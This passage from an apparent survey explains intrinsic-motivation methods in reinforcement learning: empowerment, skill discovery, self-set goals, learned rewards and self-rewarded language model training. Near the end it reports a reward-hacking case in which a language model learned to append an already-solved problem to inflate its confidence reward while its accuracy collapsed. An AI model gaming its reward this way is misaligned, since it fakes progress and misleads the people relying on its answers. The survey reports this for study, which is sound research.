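Belikov thinks this problem probably has no solution inside the agent, and proposes changing the environment. People eventually stop playing games because they have to eat. If every action uses energy, and low energy makes the agent's movements less reliable, then staying with a toy eventually lowers its empowerment. To keep its empowerment, the agent would have to find food, even though it gets no reward for eating. Klyubin and colleagues had similarly suggested that an agent that looks far enough ahead should avoid predators, because once it is dead all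 its actions have the same effect and its empowerment drops to zero.

Other agents might also disturb a comfortable position or compete for it, though Belikov notes that they could just as well divide the toys among themselves. He has proposed an experiment with predators, prey and limited energy to test these ideas, but has not reported results. Even if limited energy works as he hopes, a robot could alternate between its toy and its charger.

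A designer can also restrict which effects count. The formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future the agent tries to control. A sensor that covers the robot's position but not the notebook would remove the incentive to scribble. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to a person's influence instead of the robot's. In both cases, the designer again has to decide what matters.

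### Learning skills without a task

Single movements are too small to be much use as options. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to longer patterns of behaviour, called skills. Its method, DIAYN, learns a set of skills without a task reward.

At the start of each run, the program draws a label z at random, say a number from one to six. The policy receives this label along with every observation and uses it for the whole run. A classifier looks at each situation the agent reaches and estimates the probability of each label. The agent's reward is

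r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and p(z) is the chance of drawing it, here 1/6.

At first the classifier can only guess, so q is also 1/6 and the reward is zero. Suppose the agent happens to go left slightly more often when the label is three. The classifier learns this, so going left under label three gets a slightly higher reward, which strengthens the tendency. Once q reaches 0.9, the reward is about 2.4 bits. It cannot exceed log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The policy and the classifier improve together because both do better when the labels are easy to tell apart.

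DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. If two skills visit neighboring states, a random step could take the agent from one skill's states into the other's, making it harder for the classifier to identify the skill, so this bonus pushes the skills further apart. Eysenbach and colleagues keep all labels equally likely throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned how often to draw each label, but it soon drew only a handful, and the other skills got no chance to improve.

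Subtracting log p(z) affects how long the agent keeps a run going, even though the term is the same for every label. Since log q(z | s) is never above zero, an agent rewarded with it alone would do best to end each run as soon as possible. Subtracting log p(z) gives the agent a reason to stay alive when its classifier does better than chance. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest leaving the term out in tasks where finishing quickly is desirable, so this supposedly task-free reward still contains a small choice about the task.

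They tried the method on several simulated bodies. A simplified cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. In each of two simpler tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley, the agent learned several skills that solved the task.

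Finding the skill that solves a task still requires the task reward. Eysenbach and colleagues picked the best skill for each of the three bodies and trained it further on the task. The resulting agent learned faster than one that started from random weights, but they did not count the earlier training in the comparison.

In another test, they trained a second policy to choose among the skills already learned. It chose a skill every 10 steps for a cheetah jumping hurdles and every 100 steps for an ant that had to visit five points in order. This worked better than two standard learning algorithms and the information-gain method VIME. The ant did even better when the classifier received only the ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where they moved the ant. The researchers could make this change because they knew the task involved travelling.

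### Different but useless skills

A classifier can distinguish skills that differ in trivial ways. Eysenbach and colleagues warn of this and added the bonus for random actions for that reason, but Belikov shows that it can still happen. For example, if an agent starts in the centre of a circular field and can observe its position, its skills can divide the field like slices of a cake. The classifier can then identify each skill from its direction while the agent is still near the centre. Once the classifier is certain of the label, the agent earns nothing more by walking to the edge.

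Skills that cover the whole field may not be much more useful. Eysenbach and colleagues calculated that, for a square grid and two labels, having each skill move at random within its own half is optimal or very close to it. Neither skill takes the agent to a particular cell, and adding labels may only make the regions thinner.

DIAYN also discourages two skills from ending in the same place, even if they get there in usefully different ways. Belikov's example is a robot that can put a spoon in a mug by picking up the spoon or by scooping it up with the mug. The classifier could look at whole sequences instead of single situations, but then the robot could earn its reward just by waving its arms in a different pattern for each label. Keller and colleagues found in their comparison of drives that these rewards also do poorly when agents have to learn from images.

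### Choosing goals to practise

An agent can learn to reach particular places more directly by setting them as goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses the term autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and learn to achieve them. It defines a goal as a compact description, such as the coordinates of a spot in the kitchen, paired with a function that measures success, such as one that returns 1 if the robot gets within ten centimetres of the spot and 0 otherwise.

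Before each attempt, the agent picks a goal and gives it to the policy as an extra input. Afterwards the program applies the success function and trains the policy on the result. The policy can also learn from failed attempts. If the robot aimed for the kitchen and ended up in the hall, the program can relabel the attempt as a successful trip to the hall. This method, called hindsight learning, helps with sparse reward because every attempt reaches some state that can be treated as its goal.

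Goals can take many other forms. A robot might try to reproduce an image or make a sentence such as "the cylinder is in the drawer" true, with a classifier to judge whether it has succeeded. Colas and colleagues also count DIAYN as autotelic, because its labels work as goals and the agent itself learns the classifier that tests for success.

The agent then has to decide what to practise. Some goals are too easy and others are impossible. Several methods therefore choose goals of intermediate difficulty, such as those at which the agent succeeds about half the time. But an agent also succeeds half the time at tossing a coin and getting heads, and practice will not help. To avoid this, other methods track learning progress, this time in the agent's success rate instead of its predictions. One formula in the survey is

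priority = (1 − success rate) × |change in success rate|

The table applies it to some invented goals for a house robot.

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Change (absolute) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an unlocked cupboard | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Touch the ceiling | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin and get heads | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Stack two cups | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
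| Plug in the charger | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The robot mostly practises stacking cups. It also returns to the charger, because the formula measures the size of a change but not its direction, so skills that are getting worse also get some priority. As with prediction errors, the robot has to average its success rates over many attempts, or luck with the coin could look like progress.

### Whose goals are they?

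The house robot chooses what to practise, but its designer may have chosen almost everything else. Colas and colleagues list four things an autotelic agent could learn: how to describe goals, which goals are valid, how to judge success and which goal to pick next. They call an agent autotelic even if it learns only the last of these. Most of the systems they surveyed used goals and success tests that engineers had defined in advance. A robot that picks coordinates from a map of the house can choose a spot that nobody suggested, but it cannot choose a goal that isn't a location, such as keeping the cat calm.

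They argue that the term "autotelic" can even cover Agent57, an Atari agent that chooses before each game how much weight to give novelty. The weighting can count as a goal, and the agent is autotelic if the controller that picks the weighting is considered part of it. But the controller makes its choice according to points in the game, so Agent57 sets its own goals only in a sense that still serves the designer's score.

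*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) is stricter and requires the process that generates goals to be "fully internal to the agent". It calls an agent teachable if social partners can influence that process. Even this requirement only concerns where the program generates goals. An engineer can put a fixed list of goals inside the agent as easily as outside it, as with the corridor robot's reward function.

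An agent's goals are more its own if it also learns what can be a goal. Some agents draw new goals from situations they have already reached, or train a model to generate similar ones. The designer does not have to list these goals, but they stay close to the agent's past experience, which Colas and colleagues say drastically limits the discovery of new behaviour. A system called IMAGINE goes further by recombining language to form new goals. An agent that has learned about growing plants and about blue objects could try to "grow any blue object" without having seen it done. IMAGINE learned to judge success from descriptions of its own exploration, so its vocabulary limits the goals it can form.

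In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) call the way an agent represents goals "of paramount importance". *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) still describes it as a major open challenge to build agents that can represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals.

People did not choose their basic motives either, so an agent's goals do not all belong to someone else just because someone designed its drive. While the house robot is trying to stack cups, its reward function scores stacked cups, so in the mathematical sense it pursues them for their own sake. It stops doing so when it picks another goal. Its lasting preference is for whatever is favoured by the priority formula that the designer wrote.

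Goals that nobody anticipated also make an agent hard to test. An experimenter can hold back some goals during training and see whether the agent can achieve them later, but this tests only skills that the experimenter thought of. Colas and colleagues suggest that people should also set goals for a trained agent and look for what it does well. They accept that this test is partly subjective, because the testers have to decide which skills are interesting.

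## What an internal reward can add to the designer's own

Intrinsic rewards can help an agent with limited foresight, memory or time reach a goal the designer has already expressed, but they do little to widen the range of goals a designer can express.

### Goals that a simple reward cannot express

A reward function usually depends only on the current situation, the agent's action and the situation that follows. Researchers call this a Markov reward, and the corridor robot's "1 for arriving at D" is an example. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed this way. They treated a task as a preference among possible behaviours, for example a set of acceptable policies that should all earn more than the others.

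Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, showing a red or a green light in each. Its owner wants the rooms to get different colours and doesn't mind which gets which. A Markov reward assigns one number to each colour in each room, so on a round trip the two acceptable policies earn K_red + H_green and K_green + H_red. The two unacceptable policies, which show the same colour in both rooms, earn K_red + H_red and K_green + H_green. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the owner chooses. (Discounting changes the weight of each room but not the argument.)

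Abel and colleagues give a case with the same structure, and another in which a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no matching reward, and the share with no match grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a ranking of policies, whereas Abel and colleagues gave only counterexamples.

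The owner can solve the problem of the lights with a reward that depends on the past, giving the robot 1 whenever its light differs from the one it showed in the last room. Adding the last colour to the robot's state makes this reward Markov. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and others later resolved a counterexample by constructing a richer state in this way. Another of their counterexamples concerns policies that differ only in a place the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish those policies, but they produce identical behaviour.

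Novelty bonuses also use the agent's history. The count bonus β/√N(s) depends on how often the agent has visited a state, so it can keep a robot moving around the house, while a reward based only on the current room is the same on every visit. In this sense a novelty drive goes beyond Markov rewards. But a designer could also write "1 for entering a room you have not entered today", which would be an ordinary extrinsic reward for a cleaning robot. The result of Abel and colleagues therefore separates rewards that use the agent's history from rewards that do not, and both kinds can be intrinsic or extrinsic. A drive also supplies only the history-dependent goal that its formula describes, so a novelty bonus would lead the robot to try every combination of room and colour, including the ones its owner does not want.

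They also show that a task may have a matching reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who does not know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a reward that works everywhere.

Abel and colleagues distinguish between reward that defines a task and reward that serves as "bread crumbs" on the way to learning it, and they deliberately studied only the first. Intrinsic rewards are more useful in the second role.

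### One measure to judge the agent, another to guide it

Designers normally reward an agent for the same thing by which they judge it. Singh and colleagues separated the two in their 2010 paper. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole life, and a reward function r guides its learning along the way. In biology fitness is reproductive success, and for a house robot it could be the number of cups fetched before it wears out. The best reward function is whichever one leads to the most fitness:

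r* = arg max_r E_{E∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), E⟩} [ F(h) ]

To evaluate a candidate reward r, the researchers draw an environment E from a range of environments P, put the agent A in it, and let the agent learn for a whole lifetime with r as its only reward. They score the agent's history h with F, repeat the process in other environments, and average the scores. They then select the reward with the highest average.

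The candidate rewards include the fitness-based one, which scores fitness directly, for example by giving 1 for each cup. The best candidate therefore does at least as well on average as the fitness-based reward. Whether it does better depends on the agent and the environments.

During its life, the agent learns facts about its own environment, such as which room the cups are in. The search for a reward favours rewards that encourage behaviour useful across all the environments, such as opening cupboards. Singh and colleagues think evolution gave animals a taste for play and exploration in the same way.

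### Playing with boxes

Singh and colleagues tested this in a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Two boxes sit in two of the four corners, which allows six arrangements. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, the lid stays half open for one step, and the agent must eat on the next step or the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and satisfies its hunger for one step.

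The agent learned by Q-learning. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which assigned numbers between −1 and 1 to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes, regardless of the agent's location. In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

The next table shows the best reward function for each version beside the best fitness-based one, which depends only on whether the agent has just eaten or is hungry.

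| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
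| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both versions, agents with the best reward ate more over their lives than agents with the best fitness-based reward. The best rewards are higher when a box is half open, whether or not the agent then eats. When food comes late, a hungry agent receives −0.01 when a box is half open and −0.05 otherwise, so it gains by opening boxes. It spends the first half of its life learning where the boxes are and how to open them, before the food arrives.

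These agents also learned to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close again, and the trip to the other box is usually shorter. The agent with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited. But more play was not always better, since agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even longer and did not stop to eat.

Part of the gain in such experiments can come from a small penalty for every hungry step, which is much simpler than a drive. The best fitness-based rewards include this penalty. Because the agent's estimates start near zero, the penalty makes anything it has already tried look worse than things it hasn't, so it explores. A fitness-based reward of exactly zero for hunger did much worse. A comparison with only this weaker version would have overstated the value of the reward for opening boxes.

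The reward for opening boxes is also a borderline case of intrinsic reward, because boxes matter in this world only as a source of food. Singh and colleagues count it as intrinsic because it is only indirectly connected to fitness.

### Looking for worms

The reward in their other experiment had no such connection with the task. A simulated bird lives in a three-by-three grid made up of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird can see a worm only when they are both on the same square.

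This bird learns a world model and plans with it as far ahead as needed, but the model assumes that the bird's current observation contains everything relevant, so it has no record of which corridors the bird has just searched. It also predicts food where the bird has eaten before, even though the worm has moved.

The candidate rewards were weighted sums of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something the bird had not done recently:

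r = β_F φ_F + β_c (1 − 1/c)

Here φ_F is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took this action in this place. Before weighting, the second part of the reward is 0.5 when the bird repeats an action after two steps and 0.99 when it repeats it after a hundred. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the second part, so repeating an action after a long gap earned nearly seven times as much reward as eating.

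Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, because it usually got stuck where its model wrongly predicted food. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward, the bird ate 408.7, because it searched the corridors systematically throughout its life. The random bird is the fairer comparison, since the bird rewarded only for eating did worse than one with no reward at all. The bird with the drive still ate almost seven times as many worms as the random bird.

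Engineers already used reward shaping to add reward without changing the task. In its strict form, the extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged and has the same effect as starting the agent with better value estimates. Singh and colleagues point out that this influence disappears as the agent learns. The influence of a shaping reward for opening boxes could fade before the food appeared. The bird needs a permanent change in its behaviour, because the best policy under its faulty model is a bad one.

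These results do not account for the work of finding the reward. Singh and colleagues simulated whole lives for each candidate reward and used the fitness function to choose among them. The agent could learn to play with empty boxes because the researchers had already tested which kinds of play would increase fitness later. Evolution runs such tests over many generations, but a designer with one robot and one house cannot run that many trials.

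### Why the agent's limits matter

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) attributes the advantage of a separate reward to limits in the agent. Suppose a robot stands at the closed end of a corridor with food five squares away. At each step it considers every sequence of moves up to a fixed length, called its planning depth, and takes the first move of the best sequence. If all the sequences look equally good, it moves at random. Food is worth 1. The designer can also add a bonus of 0.1 for each step towards the food and a penalty of 0.1 for each step away. The table gives the average number of steps the robot needs to reach the food.

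| Planning depth | Without the bonus | With the bonus | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A robot that sees one step ahead cannot tell whether left or right is better until it is next to the food. It wanders for 20 steps on average before it gets there, then takes one more to reach the food. With the bonus, looking one step ahead is enough to show it the right direction. A robot that sees five steps ahead can already plan its way to the food, so the bonus doesn't help it. At depth 0, the robot does not consider the results of its moves, so the bonus doesn't help it either.

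Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern in the corridors when they made the worm always visible. They varied the planning depth from 0 to 9 and searched for the best reward at each depth, again combining a reward for eating with one for actions not taken recently. The separate reward made no difference at depth 0 or from depth 8 upwards, where the bird could plan its way to a worm from anywhere. At the depths in between it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

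To set the corridor bonus, the designer has to know where the food is. Rewarding neglected actions doesn't require that knowledge, though it will sometimes lead the bird into an empty corridor.

They also repeated the hidden-worm experiment over 200,000 steps and added a bird that could remember which corridors it had searched since its last meal. This bird ate about 1,153 worms per 10,000 steps. The forgetful bird ate about 745 with the best reward, 60 when it moved at random, and fewer than one when only eating brought reward. With the drive, the forgetful bird thus ate about 65 per cent as many worms as the bird with a suitable memory. A designer who can remove an agent's limit does better than one who adds a drive to compensate for it.

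Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward. This fits *Reward Is Enough*, whose claims concern sufficiently powerful agents. An unlimited agent looking for a cup would still explore the house because an unopened door might lead to the cup, so it would need no separate reward for opening doors.

Their unlimited agent follows the best possible rule for choosing actions from past experience in a given environment, so it already explores in the best way. No real agent starts with such a rule. More computing power lets a robot plan further ahead, but it can't reveal what is behind a door the robot has never opened. The argument does imply that a drive should suit a particular limit and may stop being useful when engineers remove that limit.

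### Learning the reward itself

Researchers can try thousands of reward functions in a grid of 36 squares, but not in a game with images. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh instead adjusted the reward gradually during the agent's life, using its experience. Their method worked only for agents that choose actions by looking ahead.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, developed a version for agents that learn a policy. Their agent contains one neural network for the policy, with weights θ, and another that calculates an intrinsic reward for each situation and action, with weights η. After each stretch of play, the program first adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of both rewards:

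θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_ex+in

It then adjusts the intrinsic reward to increase the extrinsic return alone:

η′ = η + β (∇_θ′ J_ex)(∇_η θ′)

J is the expected return, α and β set the size of each adjustment, and ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase. The second rule multiplies how much a change in the intrinsic reward would have changed the new policy by how much that change in policy would affect the score. Suppose that raising one weight in η by 1 raises a policy weight by 0.05, and that raising this policy weight by 1 adds 4 points to the score. The product is 0.2, which is positive, so the program raises the weight in η.

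Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without an intrinsic reward, and with a version that got a constant bonus for each step it stayed alive. They also tested it on simulated bodies. The learned reward improved performance in most of these environments. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they tried several settings for the learned reward and reported the best results. They also chose games in which the standard algorithm already did well but still had room to improve, so the results offer little evidence about games with very sparse rewards.

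The method cannot help an agent that has never scored. The second rule multiplies its update to η by the extrinsic return, so if every attempt scores zero, η never changes. In the 20-step task with a single reward at the end, this agent would be no better off than one with no intrinsic reward.

One way around this is to learn a reward function across many lifetimes, as Zheng, Oh and colleagues did in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), so that a new agent can benefit from what earlier agents found. The learned reward encouraged useful exploration and could also help agents that used a different learning algorithm. Unlike a policy, a reward specifies what to aim for rather than how to act, so it can still be right when the available actions have changed.

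A reward learned this way is intrinsic only in the sense that the agent computes it, because the score has shaped every part of that reward. It can make the designer's reward easier to learn from, but it gives the agent no incentive to pursue anything that has never affected the score.

### Twenty-four drives in one agent

Curiosity and similar drives do not depend on a score. Keller and colleagues compared 24 drives to measure what such drives contribute when the task plays no part in exploration. They ran every drive in the same agent, based on DreamerV3, a program that learns a world model and trains its policies on imagined sequences of events.

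One policy, trained only on intrinsic reward, explores the environment, and its experience trains the world model. A drive can therefore improve the model only by changing what the agent experiences. A second policy learns the task from experience simulated by the world model, using a network that predicts the task reward. That network is trained on rewards recorded during exploration, which do not affect the world model or the exploring policy. The researchers then score the second policy before it has practiced in the environment. They call this zero-shot control, although someone still has to supply the task reward for the recorded experience.

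The comparison used 25 tasks with simulated bodies, in which the agent received readings from the body's joints and explored for a million steps. With many of the drives, the agent reached the same overall score as one trained directly on the task reward. That score averages only the middle half of the results, so it leaves out the tasks on which the agent did worst with each drive.

Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, was harder. After 5 million steps of exploration from images, the best drive reached 51 per cent of the task-trained agent's score. Many of the drives based on control or on visiting varied situations did no better than random exploration, although they had beaten it with the simulated bodies. Keller and colleagues attribute these results to the structure of the game. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent first has to find several materials and combine them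 in the right order, and the world model has to keep track of this over a long time. Learning from images does not fully explain the results, because drives did about as well as task training when a simulated walker had to learn from images.

On the simulated bodies, the drives only matched the scores achieved with the task reward. Their advantage is that the same exploration can serve several tasks. In one test, agents explored in the environment for a standing task and then had to stand, walk and run. In another, a robot arm explored a simulated kitchen and then had to move a kettle, flip a light switch, slide a cabinet door and do three other jobs. Exploring without a task still left large gaps in what the agents could do. In the kitchen, one drive succeeded every time with the microwave, but none opened the hinged cabinet, and only one ever managed the bottom burner, in 20 per cent of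 attempts.

The Craftax results also suggest that this kind of exploration saves steps only when the agent has more than one task to learn. For a single task, the best agent that explored first needed 5.5 million steps in total, against about 3.1 million for training from scratch. For two tasks, exploring first would take 6 million steps instead of 6.2 million, and the saving would grow with each further task. This assumes that every task would benefit equally, which Keller and colleagues did not test in Craftax.

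### Which drives did best

Keller and colleagues sorted the drives into three families: curiosity, entropy and competency. The nine curiosity drives reward prediction error, disagreement or learning progress. The four entropy drives reward the agent for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited. The eleven competency drives include empowerment and the methods that learn distinguishable skills.

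All 24 drives were ranked in six settings, and the ranks were converted to a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The top four drives in each family averaged 83 for curiosity, 65 for entropy and 53 for competency. Using only the top four favors larger families, since entropy had just four drives, but competency had the most drives and still came last.

The curiosity family also includes random network distillation and Never Give Up, because both use prediction errors to measure novelty. The family's first place therefore does not show that seeking surprise is better than seeking novelty.

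The design may also undervalue control. The policy that learned the task could not use the skills that an exploring agent had discovered, so the experiment measured only the experience gathered during exploration. Keller and colleagues suggest that planning with the skills themselves might help in long tasks. They also had to simplify several of the measures. One of the empowerment rewards covers only one step ahead and omits the search for the best mix of actions that defines empowerment. Such approximations may partly explain the low ranking.

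### When more imagination hurts

Keller and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from more practice in a world model before they try the real task. They trained new task policies for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 rounds in a fixed world model, then let the agents practise in the environment. They averaged the results over seven of the best drives.

For the walker, more training in imagination improved both the first attempt and performance after practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 rounds improved the first attempt but lowered performance after practice. With 500,000 rounds, the first attempt no longer improved, and performance after practice fell much further.

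Keller and colleagues think the world model predicted familiar parts of the game well but was poor at predicting the steps needed to get further. If a model has learned a lot about collecting wood and very little about making tools, a policy that trains in it for a long time becomes very good at collecting wood and increasingly unlikely to do anything else. In the actual game, it has to unlearn this habit before it can discover what tools are for. An agent that has trained less in the world model is still flexible enough to try other things.

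A drive can therefore give an agent useful knowledge that later training partly wastes. The result also makes a drive's value harder to measure, because the same exploration can look more or less useful depending on how long researchers train the policy before testing it.

### An agent that knows only one world

In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) object that internal drives free an agent from a single task but still tie it to a single environment. An agent seeking novelty visits everything in its surroundings, and one seeking learning progress builds an accurate model of them. Either may learn a great deal that is useless elsewhere. In their example, an agent that seeks control over its surroundings in the game *Minecraft* builds a wooden fortress suited to a forest. If it then moved to a desert, general knowledge of materials and building methods would be more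 useful.

The objection applies more to what the agent has learned than to its drive. In the desert, a count of visited places starts again from zero, and a curious agent will find plenty that it cannot predict. Singh and colleagues chose rewards for their usefulness across many environments and relied on learning to adapt the agent to each one. But starting again takes time, and the formula for curiosity does not favour knowledge that will carry over to a new environment.

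The evidence from Keller and colleagues does not settle this, because their agents faced new tasks in environments they had already explored. The walker kept the same body, and the robot arm stayed in the same kitchen. In the earlier experiments, curious agents had mixed results when they moved to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

Zhou and colleagues propose a drive aimed at the agent's own knowledge, which they call representational empowerment. The agent keeps a library Z of things it knows how to do, and can modify the library by operations ω, such as combining two entries or replacing them with a more general one. Its reward is the amount of control these operations give it over the library's next form, Z′:

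RepEmp(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z)

This is the formula for ordinary empowerment, with changes to the library replacing movements and the new library replacing the next observation. As before, the reward is high when the agent can reliably produce many different results.

One example is an agent that learns melodies using a library of programs. A library with separate programs for moving up and down the scale can turn into an estimated 6 usefully different libraries, which gives log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, of variety. A library with a general program for moving in either direction and another for repeating a pattern can turn into about 18, which gives 4.2 bits. Replacing the program for moving with a neural network that can generate many kinds of melody raises the variety to 4.4 bits, but changes to the network often have unpredictable results, which reduces the total by 0.75 bits to about 3.6. The agent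 would therefore keep the general programs, which are easier to adapt on purpose than the network.

Zhou and colleagues worked out these numbers by hand and have not tested the idea in an experiment. The results depend on which operations are available and which libraries count as different, and a designer would have to settle both, at least at first. New programs also enter the library only after proving useful in some task, so extrinsic reward still determines what the agent has to work with. Zhou and colleagues criticise existing drives partly because the agent still maximises a reward and develops its knowledge only as far as that requires. But representational empowerment is also a reward, and an agent that maximised it could end up with a library that is easy to rearrange but contains little worth knowing.

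## Language models trained on rewards they generate themselves

Pretraining is a language model's initial training on human text, and a base model is one that has had no further training. In 2025, several research groups trained language models on rewards that the models calculated from their own answers. At first, the models' scores often rose about as much as they did when the rewards came from an answer key.

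### Training with an answer key

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy and each token is an action. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives the whole attempt a reward of 1 or 0, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and the program compares the attempts with one another:

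A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem. Training also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

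Answer keys are expensive because experts have to write the solutions to mathematics problems and the tests for code, and many questions have no answer that a program can check. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, add that people may one day be unable to judge the work of more capable models. They therefore looked for a reward that needs no outside judgement.

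### Rewarding confidence

Their method, Intuitor, rewards a model for being confident. Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the answer:

r = (1/|o|) Σ_i D_KL( U ‖ p_i )

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the answer, p_i is the model's probabilities for token i, and U gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a reward of zero. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.62 bits, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.99 bits. The reward is the same whether or not the favoured token is correct. The method relies on the observation that language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar questions and more confident when they are right.

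Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained several models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with and without the answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

| Model | Before training | Answer key | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
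| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 |

The smallest Qwen model in the table also improved at writing code, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its score on a programming test rose from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent. When its training rewards came from the answer key instead, it scored 8.5 per cent.

These results depended on the settings. The larger Qwen models collapsed at the start of training until the researchers simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and had the models attempt each problem more times. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 8.1 per cent on the programming test instead of 15.3. Intuitor doesn't use an answer key, but it still relies on problems that people selected and on this penalty, which ties the model to what it learned in pretraining.

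A model can also learn to raise its confidence without solving problems better. In one test, a fixed copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This raised its average confidence, but its accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the scorer changed along with the model. Rewarding low entropy instead of self-certainty led a smaller model to print the same character for every question.

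### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Another method asks a model the same question many times and treats its most common answer as the answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, used the reward

r_i = 1 if answer i matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Each model was trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical training, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

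At the start of training, the vote was right on only 37 per cent of the AIME questions, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose, for example, that the right answer is 72 and the model makes 20 attempts. Three give 15, one gives 72 and the other 16 all give different wrong numbers. The vote picks 15, so those three attempts wrongly get a reward of 1 and the right answer wrongly gets 0. But the other 16 attempts correctly get 0, so 80 per cent of the rewards are correct.

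The percentage is less reassuring than it seems because every attempt that earned a positive reward was wrong. Training makes the answer 15 more likely and the answer 72 less likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns reward and then gets a larger share of the next vote. The average score can still rise because accuracy can fall only slightly on questions the model almost never gets right, while it can improve a lot on questions where the vote is correct.

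On one competition, a smaller model's average score after training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority vote. Training therefore did more than make the original majority answers more consistent, which could not have raised the score above that accuracy. On AIME, the final score was close to the accuracy of the first vote. The program takes a new vote in every round, so the votes can improve as the model does.

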